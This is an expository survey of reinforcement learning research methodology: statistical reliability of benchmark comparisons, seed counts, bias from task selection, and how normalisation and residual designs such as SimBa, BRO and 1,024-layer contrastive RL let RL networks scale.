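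In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed using the interquartile mean (IQM) in RL after checking what the field had concluded from a few runs. Most papers reported a single mean or median across games, without showing how much it might change if the experiment were repeated. They used Atari 100k, the 400,000-frame version of the benchmark, as their test case. Its runs take little compute, so they could repeat five published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games.

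Agarwal and colleagues then drew small sets of runs from this collection, treating each set as a separate paper, and computed the overall median for each. The medians varied widely, some published figures were far from what the full collection supported, and some comparisons between algorithms no longer held. A dependable answer on this benchmark could take 50 to 100 runs per game, but papers had typically used 5 to 20. For researchers who can do only a few runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting confidence intervals and using the interquartile mean (IQM), which varies less than the median between sets of runs.

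### How many seeds are enough?

In the position paper *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) studied how many runs a trustworthy ranking takes. They chose 8 standard algorithms, including PPO and several older methods, and 14 environments small enough to run many times. Six were problems like cart-pole, Mountain Car and a simple pinball game, and the other eight were short chains of states and small grids. They ran every algorithm about 334,000 times on every environment, about 37 million runs in total.

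With that many runs, the true average of each algorithm is practically known, so Jordan's group could simulate ordinary studies. They drew 10, 25, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 scores for each pair of algorithm and environment, computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the overall scores, and checked whether the intervals contained the true values. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. A sound 95% interval should miss the true value at most 5% of the time.

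When every environment had equal weight, the confidence intervals missed the true value too often in small studies. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't trust such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds, although the caption to their graph gives 50 for the equal-weight case. Even at 100 seeds, the intervals were 0.15 wide on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Two algorithms whose scores are closer than that may well have overlapping intervals, and then the study can't show which is better.

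Equal weights are themselves a choice that can favour one algorithm. Jordan's group also tried a scheme that treats the weights as a game between two players. One player picks algorithms so as to get a high combined score, while the other sets the weights on the environments, and on the algorithms used for rescaling, so as to make that score low:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \sum_i p_i\sum_{j,k} q_{j,k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_j(X_{i,j},k)\right]$$

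Here *X* is the score of algorithm *i* on environment *j*, *g* rescales that score relative to algorithm *k*, and *p* and *q* are the two players' choices. Under the resulting weights, no algorithm can rank first just because the weights favored it. The intervals became valid with far fewer seeds, but only because they were so wide. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more.

The figure of 100 should not be treated as a general rule. It comes from small classic tasks, and nobody has run Atari 334,000 times to check it there. Jordan's group also compared eight algorithms at once and corrected for all those comparisons. The best algorithm was easier to identify when they kept only three that were far apart in performance. Few runs are enough when the differences are large. On Tanaka and Mahmood's five Atari games, DQN's 95th-percentile runs averaged 28% of the score range and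 Rainbow's 5th-percentile runs averaged 49%, so a handful of seeds would have shown that Rainbow was better on those games. Most new methods improve on the last one by much less, so comparing them takes more runs.

### Experiments on why a method works

Jordan's group doubts that researchers will ever do the computation that rigorous rankings require. The group surveyed the RL papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of 144 papers that were not mainly theoretical, 131 (91%) compared the performance of methods, and 51 (35%) contained an experiment designed to explain how a method works. The group would like explanatory experiments to become the main form of evidence, with benchmarks used to check that an idea still works in other settings.

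Their example is about exploration. The agent lives on a grid of four rooms with two goals. The nearer one, ten steps from the start, pays 5, and the farther one, 17 steps away, pays 10. One way to make the agent explore is a novelty bonus like Agent57's, here for actions it has rarely tried:

$$\tilde R = R+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\eta(s,a)}}$$

where η(*s*, *a*) counts how often the agent has taken action *a* in state *s*, and β sets the size of the bonus. Another way is to start episodes in squares that the agent has seldom visited.

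With a small β, the agent got stuck going to the nearer goal. With β at 5, the real rewards had practically no effect on its behaviour until the bonus had worn off. A good value therefore depends on the size of the rewards, and a designer could use this to build a method that adjusts β automatically. Restarting in rarely visited squares improved the agent's behaviour across much more of the map. None of the methods came close to the best possible behaviour everywhere, and Jordan and colleagues suspect this was partly because the learning rate never decreased.

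A benchmark would have reported only which method scored higher with one setting of β. The experiment also took very little compute, even with 100 runs per condition. For environments where even a second run would take too much compute, the group suggests pausing the agent partway through training, briefly switching its exploration method, measuring the effect, and restoring the saved version.

Understanding a method on a grid of four rooms does not show whether it will work with a large neural network on a screen of pixels, a gap in the proposal that the paper partly acknowledges. Someone choosing an algorithm for a new problem still needs comparisons to know which one is likely to do best.

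### The bill for one Atari comparison

Comparing two algorithms on the usual 57 Atari games takes 2 × 57 × 5 = 570 training runs with 5 seeds per game, and 11,400 with 100 seeds.

The compute needed depends on the time per run. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on about 50 games, at the traditional length of 200 million frames, take more than 1,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip working for a day), or about 4 GPU-days per run. Newer chips should be faster. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) used nearly a million GPU-hours for 162,864 policies, or about 6 each, though most of these were far smaller jobs than a full Atari run. The last row of the table assumes one hour per run, which is about what PPO needs for a billion steps of Craftax-Classic.

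| Time per run | 5 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GPU-days | 2,280 GPU-days | 45,600 GPU-days |
| 6 GPU-hours | 143 GPU-days | 2,850 GPU-days |
| 1 GPU-hour | 24 GPU-days | 475 GPU-days |

At the 2021 speed, a team with 100 GPUs would need about three weeks for the small study and 15 months for the large one. This excludes tuning, which can easily take more runs than the final comparison. Comparing image classifiers takes far fewer runs because their scores barely change from one run to the next.

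The obvious solution is to make the simulator faster. Atari emulators normally run on a computer's main processor while the neural network trains on a GPU, so the program keeps passing data between the two. If the game also runs on the GPU, thousands of copies can play in parallel. Castro lists an Atari emulator that works this way and a GPU version of MinAtar, a set of miniature games inspired by Atari. Going by the table's one-hour row, 100 seeds cost less than a quarter of what 5 seeds did in 2021.

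This reply is good but doesn't settle the matter. Only the emulator preserves the original games. Miniature games and new ones like Craftax are different tests and may not rank methods in the same order. Playing thousands of copies at once also favours algorithms that can use that much fresh experience, like PPO. Tanaka and Mahmood avoided parallel copies to stay closer to real-world conditions, where an agent usually can't act in a thousand copies of its environment at once.

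### Fewer games

A team can also save money by using fewer games or shorter runs, and both are common. Neither saving is neutral.

Tanaka and Mahmood could run DQN and Rainbow 100 times per game because they used only 5 of the 57 games. Those five are Atari-5, a subset that Matthew Aitchison and others selected statistically so that scores on it would predict scores on the whole suite. Most subsets have no such justification. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets, with five seeds per game, and found that their order could reverse depending on the games. Rainbow adds a set of improvements to DQN, and each helps more in some games than in others, so researchers who happened to use the wrong subset could conclude that the improvements were useless.

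Running more seeds makes the average score on the chosen games more precise, but the average on another set of games may still differ.

Castro advises paying less attention to overall scores and more to which individual games improved and whether they have something in common. This is a better way to learn what a method does, but it makes luck harder to rule out. If two methods are equally good and a team tests 57 games separately at the usual 5% level, it should expect about three games to show a "significant" difference by chance.

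### Shorter runs

Many papers on Atari 100k compared their new method with the one that had done best at the full 200 million frames. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, ran seven older algorithms at both lengths to test the assumption that their ranking stays the same.

At full length, the leading methods, such as C51, QRDQN and IQN, estimate the whole distribution of possible future rewards for each action instead of just the average. The simpler dueling network of 2016 splits its last layers into two parts, one estimating how good the current screen is and the other how much better or worse each action is than the rest, and adds the two estimates. The table gives the human-normalised scores on the short benchmark.

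| Algorithm | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 |

By median score, the dueling network beats every other method by more than a factor of two, and the distribution-based methods that had replaced it in full-length training do much worse. Korkmaz concludes that a whole line of research used the wrong methods for comparison. The median scores strongly support this, but the dueling network ranks only third by mean score. The winner on this benchmark therefore depends on how scores are averaged as well as on the amount of data.

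The original paper on DrQ, a method that trains on slightly altered copies of the game images, reported an 82% gain over a version of Rainbow adapted to little data. DrQ is built on the dueling network, but the paper did not compare it with a plain dueling network. Korkmaz made that comparison with the same hyperparameters and found a gain of 11%. When Agarwal's group reran DrQ with more seeds, it scored lower, and the plain network beats that score by 15%.

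Rankings can reverse like this for a fairly simple reason. A larger model can represent the right answer more accurately, but it needs more data to find it. Korkmaz builds on a known result about a simplified setting in which the value of an action is a weighted sum of *d* features. Regret is the total reward lost, over *K* episodes, compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of the episodes, it grows as

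$$d\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon K$$

where ε measures how badly the features fit the problem. Take a small model with *d* = 25 and ε = 0.02, and a large one with *d* = 100 and ε = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes the small model's regret is about 3,500 and the large one's about 10,100. After 4 million episodes the small model has lost 450,000 and the large one only 240,000. The theorem covers linear models on worst-case problems, so it shows how a reversal can happen and not that every pair of deep networks will reverse.

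The choice of the 26 games also introduced bias. According to Korkmaz, the group that created Atari 100k selected games on which either its own method, SimPLe, or Rainbow did well. SimPLe was reported to beat Rainbow, but Castro recalls that another team later tuned Rainbow properly for the short benchmark and found it significantly stronger.

### JumpStart

These cases might be exceptions. Omi and colleagues measured how often the choice of tasks changes the winner, on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. They studied offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without acting in the environment during training. They trained 10 algorithms on up to 114 datasets covering simulated robots, mazes and Atari games, and tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most algorithm-dataset pairs.

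ACT, a method that predicts short sequences of actions instead of one at a time, came first overall on the 57 datasets with continuous actions. The group then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and checked which algorithm won on each. They counted a subset as conflicting only if another algorithm came first on both the IQM and the optimality gap.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
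|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

With 25 datasets, the winner still differed from that of the full set about 10% of the time. These are ordinary sizes for a published evaluation. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms, used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for its robot tasks. Omi and colleagues found one subset of 12 that put ACT clearly first, one of 10 that favoured Decision Transformer and another of 12 that favoured an older method, BCQ. A team can pick a dozen reasonable tasks in good faith and still have a one in four or five chance of naming a different winner from the full set.

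The true rate of disagreement may be higher. The study compared each subset with the full set that contains it, so a subset of 20 datasets makes up a third of the standard. Two groups picking 20 tasks independently from a much wider pool would probably disagree more often. On the other hand, the strongest methods in the study had similar overall scores, which makes it easier for the choice of tasks to change the winner.

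The rankings also depended on whether the recordings came from people, trained agents or scripted controllers. The group compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Between different sources the average τ was about 0.17, so a pair of algorithms kept its order only about 58% of the time, little better than chance. Between random groups of datasets of the same sizes, the average τ was about 0.26.

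The choice of hyperparameters also changed results, causing more variation than the choice of seed in 92% of the pairs of algorithm and dataset. With careful tuning, plain imitation of the recorded behaviour rose from near the bottom of earlier rankings to around the middle on the continuous tasks, and a version that imitates only the better recordings came first on Atari. A team that spends its whole budget on 100 seeds of a badly tuned rival will measure that version precisely but won't learn how well the rival performs when properly tuned. Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 hyperparameter settings as a practical compromise.

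These results all come from offline agents, which learn from fixed data. Offline agents never have to explore, and algorithms in the same test learn from identical recordings, so the setting is closer to ImageNet than most of RL is. JumpStart therefore doesn't show how often the winner would change among agents that gather their own experience. Gathering experience adds another source of variation, and the Hopper study and Castro's subsets give no reason to expect steadier rankings among those agents.

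### Compared with ImageNet

The ranking of ImageNet models barely changed on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set. But the new photographs came from the same 1,000 categories, so this was easier than the tests RL failed. It was more like testing an agent on new Procgen levels than on new games.

Vision rankings also change when the tasks differ more. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked 32 vision models on 19 tasks, which included satellite pictures, medical images and simulated scenes. The ranking on a single task had an average τ of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. For seven methods on an offline RL collection, the average τ was 0.49 across 46 Atari games and 0.54 across nine control tasks. This means that a single task and the overall ranking put 80% of pairs in the same order for vision, and about 75% for Atari. The choice of tasks also changed the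 winner among 55 language models, with six different models coming first across the 70 ways of picking four of the eight tasks in a test called SuperGLUE.

So RL is less of an outlier than the comparison with ImageNet suggests. The vision models in that test differed in training method and data as well as architecture, which may have lowered the agreement. The main ImageNet designs did keep their order in Salaudeen and Hardt's retraining experiment, and RL has no comparable result. Vision researchers also all reported results on one task, so nobody could win by leaving it out.

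Dehghani and colleagues call the problem a lottery because a method is judged good only if it suits the tasks its field happens to accept. They think RL makes it easier to win unfairly, since researchers have more freedom to pick their own tasks and settings and can end up fitting the test to the method, perhaps without meaning to. An agreed test removes that freedom, but it can favor one kind of method. In GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks are about how two pieces of text relate to each other. This suits Transformers, networks that can compare every word in one text directly with every word in the other. Dehghani and colleagues argue that equally sensible tasks of another kind might have encouraged other designs, such as convolutional networks trained on large amounts of text.

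## How test tasks affected network design, 2018 to 2026

A shared test can favour one kind of network, as GLUE favours Transformers. RL's test tasks may instead have given researchers little reason to change their networks. If a small network already gets close to the best possible score on a task, a better one brings no visible improvement, so researchers adjust their algorithms to particular tasks and the networks stay much the same. This benchmark explanation starts from the premise that small networks already score well, and the linear policies that matched neural networks on Gym's robot tasks are good evidence for that premise.

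### Networks stayed small

The winner of the 2015 ImageNet contest used networks with up to 152 layers. Language models have also grown deep, and *ANCRe* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 32, 80 and 126 layers for the three sizes of Llama 3.1. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives two to five layers as typical for RL tasks in which the agent reads numbers such as joint angles. These networks are usually multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer.

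Agents that learn from pictures are a partial exception. In 2018 the IMPALA agent used a residual network to process the screen, but in such agents the layers that turn the processed picture into actions and value estimates usually remained a small MLP.

In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ma, Li and colleagues attribute this to researchers treating the network as an interchangeable part for fitting a function and working on exploration and overestimated values instead.

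Overestimation shows what that work was like. Many algorithms for robot control, including DDPG and SAC, train two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the discounted future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, the actor's weights θ move in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,Q\big(s,\pi_\theta(s)\big)$$

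where η is the learning rate. If the critic is too optimistic about some action, the actor will drift towards that action. TD3, an algorithm from 2018, therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, a method called clipped double Q-learning. Many later algorithms copied it.

### Larger networks did worse

If the benchmark explanation were the whole story, a larger network would tie with a small one on an easy task and beat it on a hard one. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, tried larger networks on 15 Control Suite tasks, with agents that learned from camera pictures. Their starting point was a version of DrQ, whose actor and critic were MLPs with two hidden layers. They replaced these with blocks of the kind found in Transformers, four for the critic and two for the actor:

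$$x\;\rightarrow\;x+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{norm}(x)\big)$$

The block normalises its input, multiplies it by a weight matrix, sets negative values to zero (the ReLU step), multiplies again, and adds back the original input (a residual connection). Across ten seeds, scores rose on a few tasks and fell on many others, in some cases catastrophically.

Bjorck and colleagues found that the larger network failed to learn its own training data on a task in which the agent swings up the pole of a cart-pole. The critic's error on stored experience rose dramatically, and its gradients grew and spiked. Overfitting had been the obvious explanation for the failure, since these agents had 500,000 steps of experience, much of it repetitive, while ImageNet has over a million training pictures. But a critic that overfits should have a very low error on its stored experience.

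Bjorck and colleagues blamed the path of the actor's gradient, which passes back through every layer of the critic. Each layer can magnify the gradient by up to the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. These limits multiply, so four layers with a limit of 3 could magnify a gradient 81 times. Spectral normalisation, which they took from work on image generators, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which sets every layer's limit to 1.

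With this change, the deep network learned steadily and lost on only one task, Walker Walk, by a narrow margin. The gain from the new architecture was larger than the gap between DrQ and a strong rival algorithm, Dreamer. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a suitable schedule for the size of the weight updates can recover the benefit of spectral normalisation. This also suggests that the problem was in training rather than in what a larger network can represent.

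### Loss of plasticity

RL networks can also fail gradually. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines plasticity as a network's ability to adapt quickly to new targets, and plasticity loss as the state in which that ability has degraded. The critic has to keep relearning throughout training because its targets, unlike an image classifier's labels, keep shifting. The targets shift because the agent's data change whenever its policy does, and because each target includes an estimate from a slowly updated copy of the critic, much as in DQN.

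*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) illustrates the effect with an agent trained on the Atari game Up'n Down for 200 million frames, with its policy saved every 10 million. For each saved policy, the paper collected screens and measured the rewards that followed, which gave a series of ordinary prediction problems. A single network trained on these problems in order became worse at fitting new ones, even though they all came from one game and practice on the early ones might have helped with the later ones.

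Researchers have proposed several possible causes for the loss of plasticity, including units that stop responding, features that become less varied, and weights that grow without limit. According to *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), none of these alone is enough to explain the loss. A crude remedy is to periodically reset the networks to random weights and let them relearn from stored experience.

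The instability explanation, which follows from this work, is that researchers sensibly kept small networks because larger ones scored worse. The benchmark explanation can't account for the lower scores, because an easy task makes a larger network pointless but shouldn't make it worse. Larger networks also did worse on hard tasks. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) enlarged SAC's MLPs from 0.1 to 17 million weights on three humanoid tasks that SAC was nowhere near solving, and the scores fell. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025), plain value networks also got worse with size when trained on many tasks at once.

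### How BRO and SimBa made larger networks work

Both designs rely on layer normalisation. For each input separately, it takes the list of numbers *x* coming out of a layer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

usually followed by a learned rescaling. However large the numbers become, the next layer receives them on the same scale.

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, trained over 15,000 agents to find a combination of techniques that would allow a larger critic. Their algorithm, BRO, is a modified SAC whose network has two-layer residual blocks, with layer normalisation after each layer. BRO also pulls all weights slightly towards zero during training, resets the networks periodically, explores optimistically and drops clipped double Q-learning. The critic has about 5 million weights,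 roughly seven times as many as a typical SAC network.

The network and the rest of the algorithm depended on each other. In an otherwise standard SAC, the BRO network performed weakly. With the rest of BRO in place, it made an enormous difference on the Control Suite's dog, a four-legged robot with 38 motors:

| Critic network, all with BRO | Average return on the dog tasks | Average value estimate |
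|---|---|---|
| BRO's network | 764 | 58 |
| Plain MLP | 167 | 120,000 |
| Residual network with spectral normalisation | 74 | 154 |

An episode in the Control Suite can't return more than 1,000 points, so the MLP's estimates were impossibly high. Spectral normalisation, which had worked for Bjorck's group, kept the estimates moderate but did not help the robot walk, so fixing one kind of instability is evidently not enough on every robot.

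Lee and colleagues' SimBa needs fewer changes to the algorithm. It has three parts:

1. It rescales each number in the observation by that number's running mean and variance, so that a fast-changing velocity doesn't drown out a joint angle.
2. Each residual block computes *x* + MLP(LayerNorm(*x*)). Nothing on the main path alters the signal, so the observation can travel to the end of the network unless a block adds something to it.
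3. A last layer normalisation keeps the signal on a steady scale just before the output.

On the humanoid and dog tasks, adding only residual connections to the MLP raised SAC's average return by 50 points, and adding only layer normalisation raised it by 150. Adding all the parts together raised it by 550.

The SimBa paper attributes the result to a bias towards simple functions. Lee and colleagues estimated how jagged a network's output is before any training, using 100 random starts per design, and compared this with performance across 12 designs of equal size. The correlation between simplicity and return was 0.54 across all the designs and 0.79 among those that rescale their observations. These correlations are suggestive, but rescaling raised returns while lowering the simplicity score, and Lee and colleagues suspect that their measure doesn't capture what rescaling does. SimBa also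 kept more of its units active than the MLP did, as one would expect if it had protected plasticity.

### SimBa-v2 and hyperspherical normalisation

Layer normalisation controls the signals in a network but lets the weights grow. If a layer's weights double while its updates stay the same size, each update makes half the relative change to the layer. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of gradient size to weight size during training. In SimBa, the ratio rose in the early layers and fell in the output layers, so parts of the network were learning at increasingly different speeds.

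Their new version, SimBa-v2, keeps the lengths fixed. After each update, the program rescales every weight vector to length 1:

$$W\leftarrow\frac{W-\eta\,\nabla_W L}{\lVert W-\eta\,\nabla_W L\rVert}$$

Here *L* is the training error. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, or a hypersphere when they have many dimensions, hence "hyperspherical normalisation". The signals get the same treatment. The residual connection becomes a weighted average of a block's input *h* and its output *h̃*, rescaled to length 1, with learned weights α:

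$$h\leftarrow\mathrm{norm}\big((1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\tilde h\big)$$

Rescaling the observation this way would lose information, because [1, 0] and [2, 0] would both become [1, 0]. SimBa-v2 therefore appends a constant, 3, before rescaling. The two observations then become about [0.32, 0, 0.95] and [0.55, 0, 0.83], which the network can tell apart.

SimBa-v2 also changes how the critic learns. It trains the critic to predict a distribution over possible returns, as C51 does, and rescales rewards by a running measure of how much returns vary.

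Lee and colleagues enlarged the critic in SimBa and SimBa-v2 from 0.3 to 17.8 million weights and tested both networks on five hard humanoid robot tasks. The two performed about equally at the smallest size, but as the critic grew, SimBa levelled off while SimBa-v2 kept improving. Since SimBa-v2 improved on the same tasks, SimBa's levelling off came from its training and not from a lack of room for improvement.

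### Which tasks improved

SimBa's results are the best place to check whether better networks help mainly on harder tasks, because they cover both easy and hard ones. The table groups the 27 Control Suite tasks by how well plain SAC did. The Humanoid and Dog tasks had a million training steps and the others half a million.

| Tasks | Number | SAC with MLP | SAC with SimBa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC already scores above 900 | 7 | 963 | 959 |
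| The rest of the easy and medium tasks | 13 | 527 | 750 |
| Humanoid and dog | 7 | 136 | 706 |

The better network made no difference on the seven tasks that SAC had nearly solved, so anyone who had tested it only on those tasks would have dropped it. A task at 963 points leaves almost no room for improvement, which partly explains the pattern. The benchmark explanation depends on this limit, because tasks that are nearly solved can barely show that one network is better than another.

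Tasks with simple robots can also be hard. Lee and colleagues found that SimBa helped more as observations got longer, and on Dog Run, whose observations have 223 numbers, it raised the return from 37 to 545. But it also raised the return from 58 to 332 on Acrobot, which has six numbers, and from 477 to 825 on a pendulum with three. On some hard tasks, results barely improved or got worse. The return on Humanoid Run went from 117 to 182. In MyoSuite, a set of tasks with a simulated muscle-driven hand, success stayed at zero on the hard version of the hand-posing task and fell from 10% to 7% on the hard key-turning task. On a humanoid standing task from another suite, HumanoidBench, the return fell from 1,030 to 907.

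Nauman and colleagues chose to test BRO on the 40 tasks where earlier methods had fallen furthest short, so the results don't show how it does on easy tasks. BRO scored above 80% of the maximum on 33 of them, compared with 18 for SR-SAC, the strongest earlier method that doesn't learn a model of its environment. The gap between BRO's network and the other networks was widest on the tasks with a simulated dog.

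The results on Gym's five MuJoCo robots are more complicated. The table's scores come from the SimBa-v2 paper. A score of 1 means matching TD3 on the Gym robots, and a full score or success on the other suites. TD7 is a later version of TD3 that learns better representations of states and actions, so it mainly improves the algorithm.

| Suite | Tasks | SAC | TD7 | SimBa | SimBa-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
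| Gym robots | 5 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| Control Suite, easier tasks | 21 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Control Suite, humanoid and dog | 7 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MyoSuite | 10 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| HumanoidBench | 14 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

On the Gym robots, TD7 scores much higher than SimBa and about the same as SimBa-v2. On the humanoid and dog tasks, SimBa scores almost four times as high as TD7. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of tasks could hide the value of a better network, but the methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the network's effect.

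Results on the Gym robots also weaken the claim that small networks had "solved" the old tasks. These tasks reward speed without an upper limit, and SimBa-v2 scores 62% above TD3. Much of its lead over the first SimBa there came from how it handles rewards. When Lee and colleagues removed reward rescaling, the lead over TD3 fell to 40%, and when they replaced the distributional critic with a standard one, it fell to 34%. The same two changes barely affected the humanoid and dog tasks. A suite whose rewards vary greatly in size favours methods that can handle that variation.

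### Is there still room on the hardest tasks?

Ma and colleagues found that SimBa also has a limit, with returns on the four hardest Control Suite tasks falling once the networks passed about 17 million weights. To test whether the tasks themselves had set that limit, they deleted a random share of the connections before training, then trained the remaining network as usual. Among networks with 109 million weights before deletion, returns rose as they deleted more, and in some cases were up to 40% higher than in the full network. Higher returns were therefore possible on these tasks, and the full networks had trained badly. Larger full networks also produced less varied features, a sign of plasticity loss.

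*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, compared parts of an agent on the Dog Run and Humanoid Run tasks. The part that learns to predict what the environment will do next could be enlarged without trouble once it had normalisation and residual connections. The critic still got worse as it grew, even with the best architecture. Both parts faced the same tasks but had to learn different things, which again suggests that the critic's problem comes from training.

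### Networks with 1,024 layers

BRO and SimBa made networks wider and left them fairly shallow. Wang and colleagues went deeper, with a different kind of algorithm. In their tasks a robot has to reach a given place or push an object to one, and the agent learns without rewards or examples to copy. The method, contrastive RL, learns by classification. After action *a* in state *s*, the critic has to pick out a state *g*⁺ that the agent really reached later in the same episode from among states taken from other episodes:

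$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{e^{f(s,a,g^{+})}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

The sum runs over all the candidates, including *g*⁺, and *f* is a score that rises as the network's summaries of the action and the goal get closer. The actor then chooses actions with a high score for its goal. The network repeats groups of four layers, each with layer normalisation, and has a residual connection around every group.

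The table shows how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the robot spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, push an object (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 times |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | about 1,000 times |

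Wang and colleagues report gains of 2 to 50 times. The largest ratios mostly reflect a starting point near zero, and a humanoid that spends 59 of 1,000 steps near its goal still fails most of the time. The absolute gains are also large. With four layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in the maze. Scores often jumped at a particular depth, such as eight layers in one ant maze and 64 in the U-shaped humanoid maze.

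In the U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, but training took 134 hours instead of about three. Only the critic was that deep; the actor had at most 512 layers, because its training error had exploded at the start of runs with 1,024.

Deep contrastive RL beat every other method on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, it only matched SAC, which used an ordinary small network and learned faster early on.

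Wang's group also deepened the networks of SAC and TD3 on the same tasks, but going beyond four layers either made no difference or hurt performance, so harder tasks alone did not make depth useful. One likely reason is that SAC and TD3 train the critic on its own changing estimates, while contrastive RL trains it on which states actually followed which. Depth did not always help contrastive RL either. When the agents learned from fixed recordings instead of their own experience, deeper networks did much worse in two of three environments and slightly better in the third.

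A further experiment separated a large network's benefit for learning from its benefit for collecting data. One network acted in the environment, while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its stored experience. The deep learner did far better than the shallow one when the acting network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow, because the stored experience covered too little of the environment. The benefit of a larger network can therefore be missed when a small network collects the data, whereas on ImageNet the pictures are fixed and do not depend on the network.

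### Borrowed parts

Hardly any of the parts that let RL networks grow came from RL. Residual connections came from ResNet in 2015, and layer normalisation came from a 2016 paper outside RL. The feedforward block was already familiar from transformers, and researchers in image classification and face recognition had scaled weights and signals to length 1 before SimBa-v2. The NFNet that helped Kapturowski's group speed up Agent57 was an image classifier. As the benchmark explanation would suggest, general network designs emerged in fields that had shared tests for them, and RL adopted them years later.

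The block that failed for Bjorck's group in 2021 has the same formula as SimBa's 2024 block. However, the earlier agents learned from pictures and the later ones from joint angles, and SimBa adds observation rescaling, a final normalisation and a penalty on large weights. When the SimBa team removed any one of its main parts, performance dropped significantly. RL researchers could read about the right block all along, but they lacked the combination that keeps it stable when the training targets change, and they could only find that by working on RL. This supports instability as the explanation for the delay.

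Researchers might have found the combination sooner if they had tested more widely. To study critic training, Nauman and colleagues ran 64 combinations of published techniques on seven Control Suite tasks and seven tasks from Meta-World, the robot-arm suite, with ten seeds for each. General methods from supervised learning, such as normalisation, beat most fixes designed for RL. Clipped double Q-learning, the standard method for reducing overestimation, often lowered scores once the network had normalisation or resets. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than methods designed to do so.

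They point out that many papers, including TD3 and SAC, tested their methods on only one suite. A fix can look necessary for years if nobody tries it with a better network on unfamiliar tasks. BRO also shows that the need for a fix can depend on the network, since several of its RL-specific additions helped networks of 1 and 5 million weights but did nothing for one of 26 million.

How well a general-purpose network component works can also depend on the test suite. Layer normalisation was essential for the dog tasks but did very poorly on Meta-World, where spectral normalisation worked best. If the field had agreed on one suite, that suite would have determined which of the two became standard.

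### Did ImageNet's networks suit other pictures?

ImageNet might also have steered network design towards networks that suit photographs in 1,000 categories. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) tested 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. When the networks reused the weights they had learned on ImageNet, their ImageNet accuracy strongly predicted their accuracy on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 when the weights were kept fixed and 0.96 when they were trained further. The link was weaker when the networks started from random weights, especially on small datasets.

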